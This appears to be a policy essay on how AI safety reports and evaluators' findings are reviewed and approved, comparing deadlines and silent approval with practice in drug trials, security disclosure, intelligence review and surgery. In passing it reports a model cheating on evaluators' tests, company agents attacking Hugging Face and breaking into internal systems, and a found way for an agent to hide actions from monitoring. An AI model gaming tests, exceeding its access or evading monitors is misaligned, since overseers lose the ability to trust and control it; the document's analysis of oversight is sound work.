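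Governments can also break silence over a text's wording. In June 2020 Britain, on behalf of six countries including the United States and India, broke silence on a United Nations declaration because one phrase resembled a slogan of the Chinese leadership. Diplomats had clearly read the text closely, looking for language that their governments could not accept.

The US government uses a similar rule to clear texts among departments. Before a department sends Congress a draft bill or official testimony, the Office of Management and Budget circulates it to the other departments concerned. The office sets a deadline for replies, and in some memoranda it warns that it will treat no reply as no objection. This process is more like the review of a system card than NATO's decision-making is, because the departments check facts as well as policy.

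Some of these memoranda came with a reply form that had separate options for agreeing, having no objection and having no comment. A department with no comment may not have formed a view. If a department doesn't return the form, the budget office can't tell which answer it would have given, or whether anyone there read the draft.

### Consent and correctness

A government decides its own position, so if its diplomats have received a text and had time to consult their capital, their silence is good evidence that the government can accept it. A reviewer doesn't decide whether a report is correct, and the report may contain flaws the reviewer hasn't noticed.

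The earlier calculation can be extended to show how much reassurance silence provides. Let *p* be the chance that a report contains a serious flaw before anyone reviews it. As before, *a* is the chance that the reviewer examines the report and *d* the chance that a reviewer who does so finds the flaw in time. If the reviewer stays silent, the chance that the report is flawed becomes

*p*(1 − *ad*) / (1 − *pad*).

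Suppose *p* is 20% and the other inputs are unchanged (*a* = 0.6, τ = 10). In the second row of the table, the reviewer truthfully says they examined the report, so *a* becomes 1.

| What the company hears | Chance of a flaw, 3 days | Chance of a flaw, 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 11% |
| "I examined it and found no serious flaw" | 16% | 3% |

Suppose there is also a 20% chance that a government finds a draft unacceptable, and that it would then break silence 95% of the time. If it stays silent, the chance that it finds the draft unacceptable falls to about 1%. Silence from a reviewer with three days lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 17%. These inputs are invented too, but the difference doesn't depend on their exact values, because a government usually knows when it dislikes a text, while a hurried reviewer usually hasn't found the flaw.

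The table also shows that replacing silence with an honest statement from the reviewer helps a lot after 20 days but little after three.

Objecting is also easier for a government than for a reviewer. France and Belgium could stop the planning for Turkey by refusing to agree, without proving it was wrong. A specialist with a vague doubt about a safety report may feel unable to hold up a launch without naming a specific error, and under silent approval the company would record the specialist as having approved.

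## Who must approve an outside evaluator's report, and what if approval never comes?

An outside evaluator often has to show its report to the developer before publishing it. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its reports on at least three OpenAI models. Without approval, METR could have published only the parts that relied on public information. OpenAI is not publicly known to have blocked a METR report, but outsiders might not hear about it if it did. Medical researchers and people who find software flaws have the same problem. Many give the company a fixed period to respond and then publish, so that the company can't stop them by staying silent.

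### What METR agreed to

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and received sensitive information. METR disclosed this in a "note on independence" at the top of each report. In its assessment of the gpt-oss tests, METR (2025) says its report on GPT-5 went through a similar review that left the conclusions unchanged.

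In a footnote to the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR described an "informal understanding" that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave the judgments about risk alone. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of this review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had used almost the same words about Codex-Max.

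OpenAI's legal right covered important parts of the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's tests that METR could not measure its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also drew some reassurance from OpenAI's private disclosures about incidents inside the company. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence but lets the company block a larger share of the report.

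OpenAI seems to have answered promptly, since METR published the Codex-Max report no more than 16 days after sending the company a preliminary version. METR removed one passage from the gpt-oss assessment at OpenAI's request.

This record is only partly reassuring, because every statement that OpenAI's review changed nothing important comes from a report that METR was able to publish. If a company approved nine reports and blocked a tenth because it was too damaging, readers would see nine statements that the conclusions were unchanged and would not know that the tenth report existed.

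METR says it accepts these terms because developers will share technical details only if evaluators keep them private, and because a company can reasonably check a text for accidental leaks. It also wants to try out methods of outside evaluation now, without the "additional friction" of a formal oversight relationship. METR had no legal power to demand access, so refusing the terms may have meant a report based on much less information. But the arrangement depends on the company's goodwill, which is most likely to run out when a finding is bad.

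### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

At the outset of the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The final report opens with a "redaction summary statement", in which METR declares that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. If the two sides had been unable to agree on how to describe an important redaction, METR would have used this statement to warn readers that something was missing.

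The marked redactions suggest what OpenAI wanted to protect. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name, some figures about the length of the transcripts, and some background on how it had trained and used the main model involved. It gave intellectual property as the reason. The background on the model could matter to readers who want to know why it behaved as it did, although METR had not set out to answer that question.

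OpenAI's influence went beyond redaction. METR made corrections and edited the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. METR had ruled out changes of tone in the earlier reports. Many of the edits may have improved the report, since OpenAI knew the incident well, but readers can't compare the two versions.

METR explained in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It acknowledged that these considerations affected its "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive claims. This shows that a company can influence a report without asking for anything to be removed.

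OpenAI could also limit the report by limiting the questions. The two sides agreed on seven, covering a period that ended on 13 July 2026, before the agents had finished breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought the later break-in probably mattered more for judging the incident's severity, according to a New York Times story in The Indian Express, *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) accused OpenAI of keeping an earlier incident out of the investigation. He argued that OpenAI had known about message boards that its agents created on the public internet during harmless search tasks, but disclosed them only after other researchers had published the story.

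Readers cannot learn about out-of-scope questions from a redaction statement, because the evaluator never writes the passages that the company might have wanted to remove. METR listed the main topics it had not covered, which helps, but it could not list incidents it did not know about.

### Different terms for different reports

The terms differ a good deal between engagements, even with the same organisations. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected future evaluations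 to be more transparent.

METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could approve which pieces of its private evidence METR disclosed, but had "no editorial control", according to METR's thread about the report. The report carries a redaction statement like the one in the Hugging Face report.

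| Report | What the company could do | What the evaluator could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | Approve or block text based on non-public information | That the company had this right |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Redact sensitive information from a summary | Not what it had redacted |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether important information was missing |
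| METR on four companies, 2026 | Decide which private evidence to disclose | Whether important information was missing |
| Apollo Research on OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, are the first in the table to limit OpenAI's reasons for requesting removals. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". If Apollo learns something from an OpenAI employee and can't establish it independently, it needs a formal attestation from OpenAI before publishing it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The quoted terms set no deadline for OpenAI to request removals or decide on an attestation, so a slow answer could still delay publication.

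The other agreements from November are more restrictive. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI would in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they could speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement confirms that OpenAI selects those staff.

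Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also thought the agreements would make it easy to hide things. They may have a grievance, but the firings may also make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell an evaluator, because the stated reason was, roughly, that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

By contrast, one arrangement let the evaluator publicly assess the company's redactions. When Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, it showed METR both the full draft and the version it planned to publish. METR (2025) then published its judgment that the redactions were justified on balance. Readers still had to trust METR, but they did not have to rely only on Anthropic's view of what it could safely leave out.

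### Drug companies and the trials they pay for

Drug companies also review reports on their own products. A company that pays for a trial usually has a contract with the doctors who run it, which may let the company read the paper before the doctors submit it to a journal. Many contracts give the company a fixed period to comment, commonly 30 to 60 days, and some allow a further delay so the company can apply for a patent. The doctors may then publish even if the company has not answered.

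Older contracts often gave the company more power. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials that ethics committees in Denmark had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty protocols constrained publication in some way. In 22, the company owned the data, had to approve the paper, or both. None of the published papers mentioned the constraints.

Kasenda and colleagues (2016) studied a larger group of trials, which ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of 647 protocols with industry involvement, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those let the company review or reject proposed papers. Most of the later papers didn't report the agreement. In 25 cases the authors' statements suggested that they had been free to publish without restrictions, but 18 of those protocols contained them.

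The figure of 393 combines the right to reject a paper, which lets a company suppress it, with the much weaker right to comment for a period such as 45 days, which lets a company improve the paper or delay it a little. The protocols also show only what companies were entitled to do, not how often they did it. These trials began more than 20 years ago. In 2001 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would not publish trials whose sponsors could withhold the results. When Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed 107 American medical schools, more than 85% said they would refuse a contract that let the sponsor decide whether to publish.

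Betty Dong's experience at the University of California, San Francisco, shows what can happen without such a rule. Dong, a researcher there, compared Synthroid, a leading thyroid drug, with three cheaper versions and had found by 1990 that all four were equivalent. Her contract forbade publication without the manufacturer's written consent. A medical journal accepted her paper, but she withdrew it in January 1995, shortly before it was due to appear, because the manufacturer threatened legal action and the university would not defend her. The journal published it in April 1997, after a newspaper had reported the dispute. The manufacturer argued that the study was badly flawed, but it could have made that argument in a published reply.

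METR has been more open than most of these medical authors, since it prints the company's rights at the top of its reports. But it has less bargaining power, because OpenAI can release a model without a report from METR. Universities and journal editors can insist on better contracts because a drug company needs doctors to run its trials and wants journals to print the results.

### Ninety days to fix a software flaw

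People who find security flaws in software often go further than the medical contracts do. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives the maker 90 days from being told of a flaw to release a fix. If the maker misses that deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix.

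Makers nearly always act before the deadline. Project Zero's own figures show that by July 2019 they had fixed about 96% of the flaws in time. Of 376 flaws reported between 2019 and 2021, makers had fixed 351, or 93%, according to a later analysis by the team. In 2021 they took 52 days on average, down from about 80 three years earlier, and missed the deadline only once.

These figures don't prove that the deadline was responsible, because makers were getting better at security for other reasons too. Arora and colleagues (2010) provide some independent support. They studied patches from many software companies and found that makers were almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public.

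A fixed deadline can also put users at risk for little benefit. In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft had asked it to wait, and complained that the decision felt less like a principle than a "gotcha". The next month Project Zero introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for makers that have replied and set a date for a fix. The grace period does not cover makers that have said nothing.

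In 2025 Project Zero also began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw to the product's maker, which product is affected and when the 90 days end, without giving technical details. The public therefore knows that a flaw has been reported while the maker is still considering it, whereas a blocked report on an AI model could go unnoticed.

Project Zero can set its own rules because its researchers can study software that anyone can get, and they have usually signed no agreement with the maker. An evaluator that tests a public model through an ordinary account is in a similar position. But METR's most valuable evidence came from inside OpenAI, so METR would have to negotiate a deadline as part of its access agreement.

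### Former intelligence officers

American intelligence officers are closer to METR's position, because they learned the secrets from the agency that reviews their writing. They sign a lifelong promise to submit certain books, articles and speeches for prepublication review, which checks for classified information, and they need the agency's explicit approval. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without that approval. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed the government to take his profits, even though the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

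The usual 30-day standard goes back to a 1972 case about another former CIA officer, Victor Marchetti, in which a federal appeals court said the CIA should answer within that time. But an author who has heard nothing after 30 days still has no permission to publish, and can wait, ask again or go to court.

Long manuscripts often take much longer. In 2019 five former officials and military personnel challenged the system in what became *Edgar v. Haines*. According to their complaint, Melvin Goodman, formerly of the CIA, had waited 11 months for a decision on one book. Mark Fallon, a former Navy investigator who had written about the torture of prisoners, had waited more than seven months and received 113 redactions. The plaintiffs argued that the rules were vague and lacked firm deadlines, and that reviewers could favour authors who praised the agencies.

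The plaintiffs lost in 2021, when the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that they had the right to sue but that the system was a reasonable way to protect secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. The plaintiffs had challenged the rules as a whole, so the decision doesn't mean that every delay they described was reasonable.

John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, submitted a critical memoir for government review on 30 December 2019. After four months of changes, the official in charge of the review told him she saw no more classified information in it. The White House never sent the approval letter and began a second review without telling him. Bolton published the book in June 2020. A judge refused to block it because copies were already in circulation, but thought Bolton had probably exposed secrets and might lose his profits.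 The review official later alleged that political appointees had interfered. The Justice Department dropped its case against Bolton in 2021.

Bolton was famous and had a publisher and a book that people wanted to read. An evaluator that broke an agreement would, like him, risk a lawsuit, and it would be unlikely to get access from any developer again.

### Who gains from silence?

Counting silence as approval seems good when a developer reviews an outside evaluator's report, because the main danger to the public is that a true but unwelcome finding is never published. It seems bad when colleagues review a system card, where the main danger is letting a flawed card or an unsafe model through.

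The two reviewers also have different incentives. Under silent approval, a specialist can save time by ignoring a draft system card, and the card is still released. Under explicit approval, a developer can block a critical report by ignoring it. If the evaluator may instead publish after 30 days of silence, the developer has to read the report before then to protect its secrets. Silent approval could therefore lower *a*, the chance that the reviewer examines the document, for the specialist and raise it for the developer.

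The case for explicit approval is that some information does lasting damage once it is public. Suppose that evaluators submit 1,000 reports, and 100 of them accidentally contain a dangerous detail. A developer that reads one of these reports spots the detail 95% of the time and has it removed. If silence counts as approval after 30 days, suppose the developer reads 98% of the reports. The number of dangerous details that get out is

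100 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 7.

Under explicit approval, the developer has less reason to hurry. Suppose it reads and approves 80% of the reports and never answers the rest. Then

100 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 4

details get out, and 200 reports never appear. Explicit approval prevents about three leaks at the cost of 200 reports. With these invented numbers, it is the better rule only if a leak does roughly 70 times as much harm as the loss of a report.

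That seems unlikely for a trade secret from the public's point of view, although the developer may disagree. It could easily be true of working instructions that would help someone make a pathogen.

A deadline also solves only the problem of silence, since a developer can meet it by answering on day 29 and marking half the report as confidential. Evaluators also need limits on the reasons a developer can give for withholding material, as in Apollo's agreement, or the right to tell readers what kind of information is missing. If the terms are too demanding, a developer may not invite evaluators at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property. But regulators in those industries can require access, while OpenAI's arrangements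 with METR have been voluntary.

### Dangerous details

The 90-day rule for software works partly because the maker can fix the flaw. Once most users have installed the fix, the published details are much less useful to an attacker. OpenAI could also fix the flaws that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring. Their work ended on 11 August 2026, and the summary came out 72 days later, on 22 October. By then OpenAI had told them that it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, though they had not verified this. Under Project Zero's rule, they could have expected to publish the technical details within a few weeks of the summary, which would also have let other researchers check whether the patches worked.

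Silence should not count as permission to publish dangerous biological information, because biology can't be patched like software. If an evaluator gets a model to explain a difficult step in making a pathogen, the explanation will be as dangerous after 90 days as it was on the first. The developer can improve the model's safeguards, but that won't make a published copy of the explanation any less dangerous.

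An evaluator can usually separate such details from its conclusion. It can report that a model gave substantial help with a dangerous task, and say how many experts judged the answers and how they scored them, without printing the answers. The evaluator could then publish the conclusion after a fixed period even if the developer hadn't approved the details. Readers would have to take more on trust, and some details would be hard to separate from the conclusion, since even the name of the task might help a malicious reader. The developer knows its model's risks well but has a reason to call an embarrassing finding dangerous, while the evaluator has a reason to publish its best evidence.

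## Which review rules keep a deadline without approving by silence?

A company can keep a firm review deadline without treating silence as approval if its rules set another consequence for an unfinished review. It can pause the clock, record that nobody examined a chapter, or delay the release. It can also start reviews earlier so that the last few days matter less, or require those who want to release a model to prove that it is safe enough. Nobody has run a controlled test of any of these rules on frontier models, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

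### Stopping or extending the clock

The FDA must respond to a new drug application by a deadline, but it doesn't have to approve the drug. If its reviewers can't resolve a problem in time, the FDA sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists what is wrong. Sending the letter meets the deadline, the drug stays off the market, and a new review period begins when the company resubmits. The agency can also reject an incomplete application within the first 60 days, and it can extend a review by three months if the company submits major new data.

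In 2012 the FDA also began the review period for drugs with a new active ingredient after the 60-day check for completeness, instead of on the day the application arrived. This gave reviewers two more months, for a total of 12 months from submission for most drugs and eight for urgent ones. The FDA promised more meetings with applicants, including one before submission to agree on what a complete application would contain and one near the end of the review to discuss unresolved problems and plans for managing the drug's risks. It also promised an update halfway through about any significant problems. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the old deadlines had left too little time for discussing unresolved problems and risk management.

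The consultancy Eastern Research Group independently assessed the programme by comparing its applications with those from the years just before. Its final report in 2016 found that communication had improved and that more applications won approval in the first round of review. The FDA and the drug industry kept the programme when they renegotiated the deadlines the following year.

This is good evidence that a regulator can add time and meetings to a review without increasing the total delay, since a second round usually delays a company by far more than two months. It is weak evidence about safety. First-round approvals could have risen because companies fixed problems earlier, the drugs were better, or reviewers became more lenient. The assessment covered the review process and didn't test whether the approved drugs caused fewer problems once on sale.

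European regulators stop the clock more freely. The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess a new medicine, but days when the company is answering the agency's questions don't count. The reviewers keep their working time, but nobody can predict the end date.

A stopping rule would have paused METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from the late warning of a possible bug until METR had a working model.

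OpenAI already uses a strict version of this rule during training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring system detects worrying behaviour by a model. If the alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if the check is unfinished. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

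Pausing one training task is much less disruptive than moving a launch, so OpenAI's rule for alerts doesn't show that the company would accept a similar rule for system cards. Some findings also take a long time to resolve. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR estimates that a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. If a serious finding appears on day eight of a ten-day review, two extra days probably won't settle it. It would be better to stop the clock, establish the basic facts and then set a new date.

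Both sides can abuse a rule that pauses the review clock. A reviewer can keep asking for one more file, and a developer can send files late and blame the reviewer for the delay. Publishing how long each pause lasted and why would make this harder. A minimum window, like the 20 business days in the EU's code, avoids the problem but doesn't help a reviewer who gets the files on day 19.

### Recording that nobody looked

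A company can also keep the deadline fixed and require each named reviewer to record one of three answers: "approve", "object" or "not examined". If a reviewer hasn't answered by the deadline, the company records "not examined". The published system card lists the chapters that nobody examined.

This takes very little effort and removes the false claim that a silent reviewer approved. But if the card goes out anyway, flaws get through as often as under silent approval. The record helps only if somebody acts on it, for example if an executive finds another specialist for an unread chapter or a reader gives that chapter less weight.

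Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence to judge a set of accounts have long been able to issue a "disclaimer of opinion", which is neither an approval nor an objection. In 2024 the British government used disclaimers to clear a large backlog in the audits of English councils. It gave councils until 13 December to publish audited accounts for all years up to 2022–23, and auditors who couldn't finish in time had to disclaim. They issued hundreds of disclaimers.

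The deadline cleared most of the backlog without requiring anyone to pretend they had checked the accounts. But the accounts remained unchecked, so the next year's auditors had no reliable opening figures. A developer that publishes "not examined" for the same chapter in several consecutive system cards would have a similar problem, because each new model's evaluation builds on conclusions about the last one.

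Apollo Research will similarly list the questions it couldn't assess in its two reports at OpenAI, according to the terms thezvi quotes. An outside evaluator has good reason to do this, because its reputation suffers if readers assume it checked something it didn't. An employee who has to tell a busy launch team "I haven't read it" has less to gain. The employee may feel pressure to tick "approve" if ticking "not examined" would delay the launch, but if it has no consequences, it becomes an easy way to skip the review.

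### What compulsory checklists did in surgery

The main objection to making reviewers answer is that people will sign without doing the work. Surgery offers a large test of this in the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The team goes through its 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and count the sponges.

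| Study | Setting | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues (2009) | Eight hospitals in eight countries | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 11.0% before, 7.0% after |
| Urbach and colleagues (2014) | 101 hospitals in Ontario, compulsory | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not significant) | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues (2015) | Two Norwegian hospitals, random order of introduction | 1.6% before, 1.0% after (not significant) | 19.9% before, 11.5% after |

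The 2009 study reported large gains, and a change in what the teams did may help explain them. The share of patients who received all six of the basic safety steps the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57% when the teams began using the checklist.

Ontario then made hospitals report publicly whether they used the checklist. Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations in the three months before and after each hospital introduced the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but neither deaths nor complications fell significantly.

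One explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks, as the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested in an editorial published with the Ontario study. Levy and colleagues (2012) saw this at a children's hospital in Texas. In all 142 operations they watched, the hospital recorded all 13 checks due before the first cut as done, but on average the teams did only four of them.

Three months may also have been too short for teams to learn a new routine, and Ontario's hospitals may have had less room to improve. The results are also compatible with a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, which would be worthwhile. The 2009 study may have overstated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and the staff knew that researchers were watching. Complications still fell sharply in the Norwegian trial, which is stronger on this point because each surgical department's start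 time was chosen at random.

South Carolina later tried a voluntary checklist programme with training and support. Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the 14 hospitals that completed it and rose slightly in the others. Hospitals that complete a voluntary programme may be better run anyway, but the result fits the view that ordering hospitals to use a checklist is not enough on its own.

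The Ontario study shows that near-perfect paperwork can go with little or no measurable improvement, not that compulsory signatures do harm. The earlier calculation predicts this result when most non-readers sign anyway (a high *s*). A developer that requires an answer from every reviewer should therefore ask questions that are hard to answer without reading, such as which results the reviewer recalculated or which claim in the chapter has the weakest support. It could also plant a harmless error in some drafts, count how many approving reviewers report it, and remove it before publication.

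### Testing before the final window

Some evaluators want much of the review to happen earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as Axios reported. He expects a capable misaligned model to do damage while the company is still training or testing it.

METR argues that a powerful AI model can be dangerous before it has any customers, because outsiders can steal it, employees can misuse it, or it can act against its developer during training. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because most of the danger is to the people who buy and use them. Withdrawing an AI model from sale prevents misuse by customers, but thieves can still steal the trained model. METR therefore wants developers to forecast dangerous capabilities before training and to test for them before widespread internal use at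 the latest. It still considers pre-release tests necessary.

UK AISI now shares part of this view. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are emerging earlier, during development. Developers agree in principle. The policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* typically provide for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. The open questions are how much outsiders take part in the early tests and whether a bad result stops anything.

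Earlier testing also leaves more of the last review window for finding flaws. An evaluator who needs four days to learn the developer's systems has only six left in a ten-day window. With τ = 10 as before, that evaluator has a 45% chance of finding a given flaw, compared with 63% for one who already knows the systems.

But an early test can miss problems that appear only in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings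 of the test. Running the same kind of test for more weeks won't solve that problem.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. OpenAI replied that it wanted the right only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, but that it did reserve the right to approve reports by evaluators new to working with it.

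On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models stay off limits. Anthropic plans three levels of access:

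| Level | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio | Narrowly defined reviews | Anthropic must approve |
| Middle | None named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require limited redactions |
| Highest | METR | Similar to an employee's | Same as the middle level |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, outside the excluded categories, Anthropic's staff can talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, and that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can choose and dismiss its examiners.

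OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. thezvi notes that the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and that none of the initial projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project was narrower than METR had proposed. A possible second Transluce project in early 2027 would deal more directly with release decisions, because OpenAI would explain how test results affect them.

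Deep access has already led to an unwelcome public finding. After a long investigation at Anthropic, METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the trend, and METR told readers that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were missing, so readers couldn't fully check METR's conclusion.

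Working inside a company can also make evaluators less independent. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. The companies mainly worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would stop staff embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but companies would have even fewer experienced evaluators to choose from.

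An embedded team has far more time than one that gets a week before launch, but none of these agreements gives it a vote on the release.

### Making the developer prove its case

Google DeepMind already requires safety cases for some models. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), each one covers a system's use in a particular context. The argument starts with a main claim, such as "this model can't give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon". Smaller claims support it, for instance that the model lacks certain knowledge and that its safeguards block certain requests, and each has its own evidence. A reviewer can then see which conclusion fails if one test turns out to be wrong.

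*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Under most current arrangements, a release goes ahead if an outside evaluator runs out of time before finding a problem. If the developer had to show that the system was safe enough before proceeding, missing evidence would leave its case incomplete, and the work should stop. Congress made a similar change for new chemicals in 2016.

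In Britain, the operator of an offshore oil platform must submit a safety case, and the platform can't operate until the regulator accepts it. Britain adopted this approach after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because the behaviour of new models is harder to predict than that of aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not a model's later use.

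By 18 November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, research, internal use and public release, and a model needs a safety review before it can move to the next. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. It does not say that an outsider must approve any of these steps. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI called in December for shared rules that would require all developers to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed capability thresholds, but it did not specify the thresholds.

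Critics of safety cases usually worry that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson has warned that safety cases can encourage confirmation bias for this reason, and would prefer engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The loss of a British military aircraft illustrates her worry, because requiring a written safety argument had not prevented one-sided reasoning or sign-off without reading. The aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had signed off the work without reading the manufacturer's reports.

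OpenAI's guidelines ask for dissents and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must then approve, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He welcomes the guidelines but wants the board and technical staff to have a veto too, so that approval isn't concentrated at one level of management. He also doubts that listing the known risks one by one is enough for very advanced models. Recorded dissent has worked before, as with the State Department's objection to the 2002 estimate on Iraq, but readers can overlook it. A stronger check would be to pay a separate team to write the best case against the release, with access to the same evidence and equal space in the report.

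### A ten-day review of a system card

In this hypothetical procedure, which no company is known to use, three named specialists each have ten working days to review one chapter of a draft system card. By the deadline, two have approved their chapters. The third, who is reviewing the safeguards chapter, hasn't answered.

| Rule | What happens on day ten | What readers learn about the gap |
|---|---|---|
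| Silent approval | The card goes out with three recorded approvals | Nothing |
| Explicit approval | The card waits for the third specialist or a replacement | Nothing, but somebody must sign before publication |
| A clock that stops | If the specialist was waiting for files from day three to day five, the deadline moves to day twelve. If the specialist just didn't answer, the rule makes no difference | The reason for the delay, if the company publishes it |
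| Three possible answers | The company records "not examined", and the card can go out | Nobody examined the safeguards chapter |
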